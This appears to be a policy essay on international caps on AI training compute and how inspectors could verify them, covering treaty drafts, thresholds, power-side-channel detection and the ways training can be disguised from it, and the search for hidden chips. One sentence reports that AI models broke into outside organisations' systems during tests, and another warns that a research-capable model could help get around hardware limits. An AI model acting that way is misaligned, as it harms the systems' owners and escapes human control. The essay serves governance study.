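The official list at the launch had 22 signatories, representing the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. (Finland's president and prime minister both signed.) The list stayed open, and a day later *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

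On 9 November, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, announced a second text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Seven companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to plan ways of shutting their models down, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the call has no means of enforcement.

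### An agreement for middle powers

One draft agreement to prevent artificial superintelligence would let middle powers begin without the United States or China. Middle powers are countries that have some influence over AI but cannot compete with those two superpowers in developing it. Artificial superintelligence means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and the drafters fear it could wipe out humanity or give its owner permanent dominance over everyone else. At present, a middle power's main alternative is to ally itself with a superpower and hope that the winner of the AI race will respect its sovereignty, which the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager".

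The draft does not itself set a compute cap. Members would adopt a separate set of rules on training and inspections, which the drafters suggest taking from the US-Chinese agreement described below. The draft itself contributes a plan for making other countries accept the same rules.

As a first step, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent, since it restricts trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

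The agreement would also set red lines for AI research and development outside its rules, each with a penalty fixed in advance. As a country moved to more dangerous work, the penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together. A superpower would therefore know what to expect before it crossed a red line, and would find it harder to single out one member for punishment.

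In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence by arguing that the most dangerous projects pose an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. That would stretch existing law a long way, because the UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and few governments would describe a training run as an armed attack. A middle power also seems unlikely to bomb a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

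The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The drafters chose these figures so that members would not have to confront a superpower while too weak to influence it. The population condition is harder to meet. The 20 countries that first signed the September call produce roughly 15% of world GDP at market exchange rates but have only about 6% of the world's people. The EU and India together would just about meet both conditions. Without India, the coalition would need several populous countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, and most of these have more urgent concerns than superintelligence.

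As the coalition grew, staying outside would do a country more harm. The drafters expect that at some point either superpower could seriously damage the other by joining. If China joined, for example, the United States would face an embargo by China as well as by the middle powers. Each superpower would then have a reason to join before its rival did, to avoid being isolated.

This reasoning assumes that both powers would rather accept limits than keep racing. The trailing power probably has more reason to accept them, because a halt would stop its rival from pulling further ahead, while the leader would be giving up an advantage. The drafters admit that a superpower close to superintelligence might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory, so they want the coalition to form early.

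### A cap led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start with the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose founder has warned for years that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up if only those two countries stopped. On these estimates, middle powers that capped only their own training would delay superintelligence very little, since others are already ahead of them.

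The proposed rules depend on the size of a training run:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no permission.

A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which improves or adapts a model after its main training run. Under one published version of the treaty text, a government would report each planned run in advance, with the training code and an estimate of the compute. The run could go ahead if the international inspectorate did not respond within 30 days, though the inspectorate could extend this deadline. It could also ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's behaviour was worrying. The treaty's governing council could vote by a two-thirds majority to allow larger runs for uses such as medical technology and self-driving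 cars.

The cap of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU imposes extra duties. Ten thousand H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation would reach the cap in less than three days, so it would end frontier training as companies now practise it.

Members would also have to find the chips they already have, gather them at monitored sites and track all new ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% utilisation, they would need about five years to reach the cap:

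16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) = 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

However, the same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days. A small group of chips outside the monitored sites could carry out a run that needs approval, and the group's size alone would not reveal it. Someone who secretly linked ten such groups could reach the full cap in six months, if the connections did not slow the training.

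The United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council governing the agreement. The council could admit others, but Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly. MIRI says that in urgent cases a technical body could adjust the thresholds at once, and the change would last 30 days unless the council objected. Smaller countries in the agreement would thus accept limits that the United States and China could change.

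Members would not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries began working towards superintelligence, members would respond first with sanctions, then with cyber operations, and then by seizing or disabling its hardware. MIRI's *Summary* adds that the agreement would recognise a right to conduct narrow military operations against facilities used for this work as a last resort. Members of a nuclear-weapon-free zone ask outside powers for promises, whereas members of this agreement would threaten non-members, whose consent would not matter much.

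As a reward for joining, members could also use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Leaving would be much harder than leaving the landmine convention. A departing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and would still face the same measures if it then raced for superintelligence.

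Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead and that inspections might leak secrets. They also accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures. The two governments have since started talking, but their pledges so far do not limit training.

### Why the thresholds differ a thousandfold

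Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of such proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, reports that the draft's threshold was only 10^21 FLOP. The review also describes Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, under which only a joint international laboratory could train the larger models.

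Koopmanschap and Barten compare four more recent proposals: the one by Scher and colleagues, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and others, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The table adds Bilge's figures, taken from Scholefield and colleagues.

| Proposal | Permission or monitoring above | Prohibition above | Maximum cluster speed |
|---|---|---|---|
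| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | None given |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Bilge | 10^23 FLOP (joint laboratory only) | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The lowest and highest prohibitions differ by a factor of a thousand, partly because their drafters disagree about how much of today's industry should be allowed to continue. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues argue that setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low, so they chose a figure below many existing models. DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A model first passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, so a cap of 10^27 would let developers keep working under licence for some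 time.

The speed limits make the difference smaller in practice. *A Narrow Path* would limit a cluster to the capacity of 10,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster performs about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and would need nearly eight years to reach 10^27, so the speed limit would constrain training long before the cap did. Aguirre's limit is ten times higher, and a cluster at that limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in nine and a half months.

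The drafters have also raised their thresholds over time. Miotti helped write both the 2023 treaty, which set a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, and *A Narrow Path*, which requires no licence below 10^25. By the time of the later proposal, a 10^21 threshold would have covered a great many ordinary models. Drafters who want governments to take a cap seriously probably feel some pressure to fit it to what companies already do, even though the danger of a given model hasn't changed.

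A cap could also rise on a schedule. Under the "Plan A" of Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, described in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, countries would trade shares of a limited total of computing power and hold growth to one doubling a year. The advantage over a halt is that legal projects would keep improving, so a secret project with a few smuggled chips could not keep up with them. During a halt, a secret project could catch up given enough time. But Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe.

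### Leverage and retaliation

The middle-power agreement depends on its members controlling something the superpowers need. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all joined, they could stop most of the world's production of advanced chips. But of the four, only the Netherlands was among the first signatories of the September call, which is much less demanding than the agreement.

An embargo would also do little about the chips already in use. The United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents, according to figures from Stanford HAI and Epoch AI. One per cent of them, at 40% utilisation, could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about eight months. MIRI argues that non-members' stocks would shrink as chips wore out and became obsolete. That would take several years, however, and the middle-power agreement is meant to address the concern that a superpower would need only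 one or two years.

The United States could also retaliate, since the suppliers depend on it too. TSMC uses American equipment, and Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China. Most European members of the coalition would be NATO allies. The drafters argue that acting together would spread the harm from retaliation among all members. But Washington could impose tariffs on Dutch goods alone, and the outline of the agreement does not oblige the other members to compensate Dutch exporters. A serious version of the agreement would need to provide such compensation, perhaps from a common fund.

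In an online discussion, one of the drafters accepted that the first version had not dealt with attempts to make members defect, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defected. He also thought it would be hard to tempt a government to defect if it expected even the best outcome to leave its country under American control.

That may be right, but few governments seem to believe it yet. The September call asks for stronger oversight of AI and wider access to its benefits. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed it, and in November they joined the United States in the San Francisco Declaration on technology supply chains. Governments trying to secure American chips are unlikely to start an embargo against the United States.

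A coalition led by the United States and China would have much more leverage. Together with their close allies, they control almost every stage of chip production, and most countries with many advanced chips depend on trade with one or both of them. The difficulty is getting the two countries to agree, especially while Trump rejects "globalist regulation".

### Training in countries outside the agreement

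If only some countries adopt a cap, a company can move its next training run to a country that hasn't. West Germany's 1954 promise not to make certain weapons on its own territory had a similar gap, since it left the country free to make them abroad.

Under MIRI's proposal, members would make it illegal for people and companies to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research anywhere in the world, so a researcher who moved abroad to continue such work would risk arrest. Members would also monitor remote use of their chips to stop foreign companies from training prohibited models on them.

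People are harder to control than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to this research, so a non-member could gain a lot by recruiting a few. MIRI proposes paying former AI developers to do safer research, which would make them more expensive to hire. Some would accept, but a country that wanted to win the race could offer more. A ban on teaching and publishing would also face strong legal objections in many democracies, where governments usually restrict publication only in narrow fields such as nuclear weapons.

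MIRI admits that non-members would be a burden even if they never came close to superintelligence, because members would have to keep monitoring them. Companies outside the agreement could also undercut companies inside it, and those inside would then lobby their governments to leave. Import bans on foreign AI services should reduce this competition, but not from models that anyone can download.

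Relocation matters less for the middle-power coalition because most frontier training already happens outside it. Its own cap would mainly show that its members were willing to follow the rules they wanted to impose on others.

### Models that already exceed the cap

Scher and colleagues intend their cap on new training to leave existing models in use. They want people to keep the benefits of current AI, and they think losing those benefits would make an agreement much harder to accept. They would also limit post-training to stop developers from turning an existing model into a much more capable one.

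This arrangement would favour whoever had trained the largest models before the rules took effect. American companies would keep models far above the cap, while a Japanese or Brazilian newcomer could not legally train an equivalent. The NPT similarly recognises only countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Middle powers would have good reason to ask for access to the older models in return for accepting the cap.

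It also assumes that existing models are safe enough to keep using. Since the paper came out in 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have broken into outside organisations' systems during tests, and the September call cites such incidents as a reason for stronger oversight. Scher and colleagues had warned that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Otherwise, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take much more intrusive monitoring. The same applies to a model that can do a large part of AI research, since it could help find ways around the hardware limit.

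Governments could still order companies to withdraw a dangerous model, but not recall weights that developers had already published.

### Efficiency gains

The most serious technical objection is that developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need 10^24 after about two years, and a developer could then legally train it under a cap that had once excluded it.

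The limit of 16 chips would weaken too. Training that model on 16 chips would take about 50 years today, but after two years of progress it would take five years, and after four years of progress, six months. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments would have to lower the threshold over time, which would bring more and smaller sites under the agreement and make hidden ones harder to find.

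Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Inspectors might have very little warning of another jump that size. A completely different way of building AI might not need large numbers of chips.

Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement must restrict research as well as hardware. They concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that without it, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would face the much worse choice of whether to monitor them. Under their proposal, inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

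The reply is consistent, but it makes the agreement far more demanding. Inspectors can count chips, whereas an idea for a better training method may exist only in one person's notes. It is also difficult to ban research that makes AI more capable while allowing research that makes it cheaper to run, since the same discovery can do both. Critics also worry that governments given the power to track researchers would use it for other purposes. Scher and colleagues think the greater danger to freedom is a private company building a superintelligence it can control, which might leave one to ten people in charge of the superintelligence.

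Research outside the coalition would be a bigger problem for the middle powers. MIRI expects a country with few chips to need many years to overcome a coalition's advantage in computing power. But the United States and China have most of the chips and many of the best researchers, so if they stayed outside a middle-power coalition, they could improve their methods and increase their computing power at the same time.

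### Safety tests as a condition of sale

A bloc that cannot stop foreign companies from training a model may still be able to block its sale within the bloc until they show that it is reasonably safe. This does not require a treaty with the United States or China. The EU can already restrict models on its market, though it does not generally require developers to get permission before release. Other countries could adopt similar requirements and recognise one another's tests. A company would then have to pass only once to sell in several markets, and would lose access to all of them if it failed.

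*Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* (cash.ch) reports a related criticism of the September call by AlgorithmWatch, a civil-rights organisation in Berlin. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before. He wants governments to enforce existing European law and anti-hacking laws now, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

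The tests are the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues found in 2025 that nobody knew how to make them both reliable and comprehensive. Small changes to the wording of a question could change the results considerably. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a beginner make a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would therefore require developers to give positive evidence of safety, so that any remaining doubt counted against the company.

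Tests before sale also come too late to prevent accidents during development. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require audits earlier. Once a model in development passed a compute threshold, auditors would examine the model and the company's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable. Japan, Singapore, Canada, Britain and the EU already have such institutes, so a bloc could start by auditing its own companies. To audit American and Chinese developers, it would need their consent or would have to threaten to keep them out of its market.

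This is the most practical option for now. A bloc with a large market could require tests this decade without persuading a superpower to stop training, but it would get less protection from models that nobody intends to sell.

### Building models together

Middle powers could also build frontier models, for instance through the "capability club" that the European Council on Foreign Relations recommends. They could afford the hardware. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 100,000 would cost around $3 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. At 40% utilisation, the chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. Keeping up would cost far more, because the club would have to buy a larger cluster every year or two. Most of the chips would also still be American designs that need US government approval.

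A club would give its members a model that no foreign government could switch off. It might also strengthen their position in later talks on a cap, since a country that trains no large models gives up nothing by promising not to. But the club would add another competitor to the race that a cap is supposed to stop. Scher and colleagues' agreement would ban its first serious project, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would be ten times faster than *A Narrow Path* permits. Aguirre's proposal would allow the project under licence, but the cluster would already be at the proposal's speed limit. Governments that want to keep both options open could agree at the start that the club's data centres will accept inspections and that the club will stop at an agreed cap if the superpowers do.

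Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that liberal democracies bargain with the United States instead. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and the American economy to become overwhelmingly dominant as a result, perhaps with 99% of world GDP. But the United States cannot be sure of beating China without help, and countries such as Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands have technology it needs. They could offer it in return for a share of the benefits.

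This is a more realistic use of middle powers' leverage than an embargo, because the United States might willingly give them what they ask for. But the bargain would speed up development, which the drafters of a cap consider the main danger. Middle powers would also have to collect their share early, for instance as chips in data centres on their own territory, because they could not enforce the rest of the bargain once the United States no longer needed their help.

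## How a limit on training compute could be checked

A bloc that adopted a compute cap would first have to check its own members, because outsiders would be unlikely to respect a rule that members might be breaking. For example, a hypothetical bloc of ten countries bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. Its members have 20 data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, several hundred smaller sites and no AI chip factories. One joint inspectorate works for all ten governments.

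Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that wherever somebody has enough chips to break a rule, those chips must be under monitoring. This gives the inspectorate three tasks:

1. keep monitored chips from breaking the cap;
2. bring new chips under monitoring;
3. find hidden capacity.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect known methods to be enough for the first two, but think finding hidden capacity becomes unworkable as caps get lower. They consider only what is technically possible. A real bloc would also have to deal with companies' legal objections and with how rival governments would check one another's inspectors.

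### How much chip time a violation takes

At 40% utilisation, one H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes 2.5 × 10^9 seconds of chip time, or about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If its operator can explain all but 0.8% of that time, the unexplained part is enough for one illegal run of that size.

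Inspectors would therefore need very complete records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a procedure called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of everything the chips do and inspectors check parts of it. The operator must then show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the operator could leave 79% of the year unexplained before a violation became possible. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower cap does not by itself weaken the monitoring of declared sites, because inspectors watch each chip individually. Their argument is reasonable for counting chips, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP requires accounts a hundred times more precise than a cap of 10^26 does.

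### Inspectors, cameras and power meters

Inspectors could start almost at once. Under Scher and Thiergart's scheme, governments declare where their AI chips are, inspectors check a random sample, and cameras and seals make sure nobody moves the chips between visits. If 100 of the 10,000 chips on a site's list were missing, inspectors who looked for 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Moving the chips into fewer buildings would help, and members could do this without changing who owns the chips.

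A chip's power draw gives some indication of what it is computing, which a camera cannot show. During training, a chip processes a batch of data and then adjusts the model's parameters, and it draws power differently in the two stages. A chip that only answers users' questions never adjusts the parameters.

Three tests in 2026 used this difference on individual chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that the chips report about themselves, such as power and temperature. The software recognised training about 98% of the time overall, but only 43% of the time when the training was disguised in the most effective way. The operator could also falsify the readings, because its own software passes them on.

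Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after showing it the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the fourth only 48–88% of the time until they added a rule to detect the parameter adjustment itself. The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69%.

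A classifier of this kind may miss a disguise that nobody has thought of. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) therefore describes a method that uses recordings of only permitted work and raises an alarm at anything that looks different. In a day of tests on one chip, the method caught all 188 periods of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for each of 10,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could ignore most isolated alarms, because a large training run uses many chips at once. But the test used a very small model, with 168 million parameters, and one false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate.

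The method also requires inspectors to record a baseline of permitted work on the operator's chips. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may later classify training as normal. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some training themselves, but Kimpson found that this doesn't detect every corrupted baseline.

A bloc with 200,000 chips might prefer one meter per building. In a large cluster, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the whole site's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1% of the time. Only one of eight ways to hide training worked well. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations,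 but the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs over a full day.

In small experiments, that way of hiding required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. On 10,000 chips, a run that normally takes 2.9 days would take between 5.6 and 10.6 days, giving inspectors more time to notice it. These results are encouraging, but they come from a model of a data centre in which the main training run took up nine-tenths of the computing load. A smaller run in a busy building would be harder to detect. Other machines with a regular cycle could also set off the alarm.

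The invented bloc permits training runs below 10^24 FLOP, so even a perfect detector of training would not be enough to check its limit. Detecting training is useful at a site that has declared none, but at a site that legally trains smaller models, inspectors also need to know how large each run is. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating a site's total computing from its power use and comparing the estimate with the declared work. They list this among the problems that still need research, because inspectors would have to know how efficiently a given program can run on a given cluster.

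### Checking the work itself

Inspectors could keep a record of the data that enters and leaves a site instead of measuring power. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Each device would calculate a hash of the passing data, a short code that changes if the data changes but cannot be used to reconstruct it. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would store the data. Inspectors could later ask for a particular item, which a secure facility would check against its hash. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

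The operator can also monitor the line that carries hashes to the inspectors to make sure it carries nothing else. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, though they think a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device would make it hard to send an illegal model out over the network, but would not stop anyone from training the model inside.

Inspectors could make large training runs difficult by slowing the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry answers to users but is too slow for efficient training across several groups. This would work well with a high cap, because such a group would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. It would reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, so the invented bloc would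 need smaller groups or a second kind of check.

Rerunning parts of a declared training run is the most direct way to check it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors choose an interval, load the copy saved at its start, repeat the declared steps with the declared data, and see whether the result matches the copy saved at its end. Repeating 1% of a run takes roughly 1% of its compute. But chips do not always produce the same numbers twice, so inspectors must accept small differences, which an operator might try to exploit. Baker and colleagues also want better tests for data and code designed to pass the check.

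Inspectors need a developer's model, data and code to repeat its work, and these are its most valuable secrets. Both sides would have to trust the computers that do the checking, which Scher and Thiergart say would be difficult. A regional bloc might find this easier than the United States and China would, since its members could jointly build and guard one small cluster. A developer would still worry that the cluster's staff might later work for a competitor.

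According to Baker and colleagues, security features inside the chips could eventually allow checks with the smallest margin of error. A chip could record what it runs and sign the record with a secret key, so that the operator could not alter it unnoticed. Some chips already have a protected mode that can certify which program is running. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that this mode did not yet support jobs spread over several AI chips, and a frontier training run can use thousands. Nvidia had said it might add such support in its next generation of chips.

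The bloc would also have to trust foreign chip designers and factories. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey which concluded that no single technique for detecting hidden tampering in a chip is good enough against a highly capable opponent. Inspectors could instead mount a separate security processor beside each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anybody opens it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought this would take one or two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Data-centre owners would probably object to a device that can destroy a $30,000 chip by mistake.

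The table compares the methods by how ready they are and how much they might reveal. Power measurements could reveal sensitive information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's design, parts of its weights and users' text. A slow meter on the whole building should reveal much less than a fast probe on each chip.

| Method | How ready it is | What it could reveal to inspectors |
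|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Available now | Number and type of chips, layout of the building |
| Power probe on each chip | Tested on single chips | Kind of work and possibly details of the model |
| Power meter for the building | Tested on simulated data | Busy periods and the rhythm of training runs |
| Network devices | Designed but not built | Hashes, and any data that inspectors ask to check |
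| Reruns of samples | Needs a trusted cluster and further research | Model, data and code, unless the cluster keeps them confidential |
| Security features in chips | Partly available, not proven against a determined state | Potentially everything the chip does, depending on its settings |

For now, the hypothetical bloc would have to rely mostly on people, including inspectors with generous access and employees who can report violations in confidence. Scher and Thiergart think such access can often make up for missing technology. If inspectors still had serious doubts about a site, Koopmanschap and Barten propose cutting its power as a last resort. That would stop any illegal training there, but it would also cut off computing services to every hospital and business that used the site, so governments would be reluctant to do it on ambiguous evidence.

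### New chips and their suppliers

If every new chip goes straight to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Members could require a licence for each import and enter the chip's serial number, owner and location in a common register. Each later sale would have to be recorded there, and inspectors would visit to check that the chips were at their registered locations. Scher and Thiergart consider such a register feasible within a year.

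The records would begin only at the border, however, unless suppliers helped. Fewer than 20 facilities in the world fabricate the most advanced chips, so a country with such a facility can count them as they leave the production line. The invented bloc has none and would need at least the following from foreign companies and their governments:

- the serial numbers and destinations of AI chips sold to its members, including chips inside finished servers;
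- a warning when a buyer resells chips or sends them to a different country;
- a promise not to deliver chips to unregistered sites;
- enough technical information to test the chips' security features independently.

Nvidia's sales records alone would not be enough. Epoch AI explains that chip companies often record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, which may be weeks or months before the chips start running in somebody else's data centre. The bloc would therefore also need the assemblers' records. Some of this information is already in the monthly reports that American companies file under the November rule. The American government might share those reports if the bloc helped it find smuggled chips, but it would probably be less willing to help enforce a cap on American companies.

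Ordinary trade statistics can show where chips are being diverted. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI. The difference is consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. A member of the bloc could similarly become a transit point without its government knowing. Comparing its trade figures with those of its neighbours would take little effort and could reveal this.

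Between visits, inspectors could use timed messages to help confirm where chips are. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. The check gives only the chip's general area, so it reveals little about a company's business. But it also might not show whether a chip was in Singapore or just across the strait in Malaysia, and inspectors who needed to know would still have to visit.

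The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make a different machine answer in the chip's place. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought versions secure enough to resist a state were at least two years away. That time has passed, but the bloc should ask for independent tests before relying on the feature. Older chips would also remain in use. Scher and Thiergart expect a new security feature to take more than a year after its introduction to reach most of the world's AI chips.

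### Finding hidden chips

Researchers can use public information to identify the owners of most AI chips, but the locations of very few. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The other 4.5 million are China's 1.12 million and 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

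Epoch AI has identified the data centres that hold only about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. It looked only for large sites, so most of the other 17 million are presumably in ordinary commercial buildings that nobody is trying to hide. But an inspector could not use Epoch AI's ownership figures to find them, because the figures do not show which country a chip is in.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that many of the 4.5 million chips could also be traced with more work, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million connected H100-equivalents could reach 10^24 FLOP in 42 minutes and 10^27, the highest of the proposed caps, in 29 days. But even a tenth of that number would be difficult to conceal, because the site would need about 100 megawatts (MW) of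 power.

Satellite images can reveal large data centres, mainly through their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, so the cooling towers or large chillers it needs are unusually large for a building that size. In the one public study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software found every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images but missed four smaller ones. A single study with so few small sites can't establish an exact detection limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

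A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses about 1 MW and can have the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. A data centre with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but those pictures also show only the outside of a building.

Electricity records are more useful to a bloc than to a distant rival, because members can order power companies to hand over the records. Data centres use a lot of electricity at a steady rate day and night. Only about 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 MW, so inspectors could plausibly visit every one in their region. But between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of them. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use electricity steadily and would have to be ruled out.

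All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not fully rule out a deliberately concealed site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. To find one, inspectors would depend more on people who know about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends looking first for the individuals and organisations most likely to do forbidden work. Investigators could follow payments for chip rentals, look for unusual hiring, interview researchers and run sting operations against owners willing to rent chips to illegal projects.

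Whistleblowers would need a secure way to reach the joint inspectorate directly, because their own government might be running the project. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and nearly ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people are involved in the project and how loyal those people are. A container with 100 chips might need only a handful of trusted employees.

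### Why a low cap is harder to police

The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach three possible caps at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 289 days | 7.9 years | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2.9 days | 29 days | 289 days |
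| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |

A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could break the invented bloc's cap in a month, but satellites reliably detect only sites at least ten times that size. To find every site that could break the cap within a year, inspectors would have to look for sites with as few as 80 chips. That minimum would rise to about 800 chips with a cap of 10^25 operations and about 8,000 with a cap of 10^26.

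A cap of around 10^26 FLOP is therefore close to the lowest that a bloc could check mainly with satellite images, and only if nobody hides a site well. A model trained with slightly less compute might already be dangerous, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a much lower figure. The bloc must accept either a greater chance of missing violations or a cap that permits riskier models.

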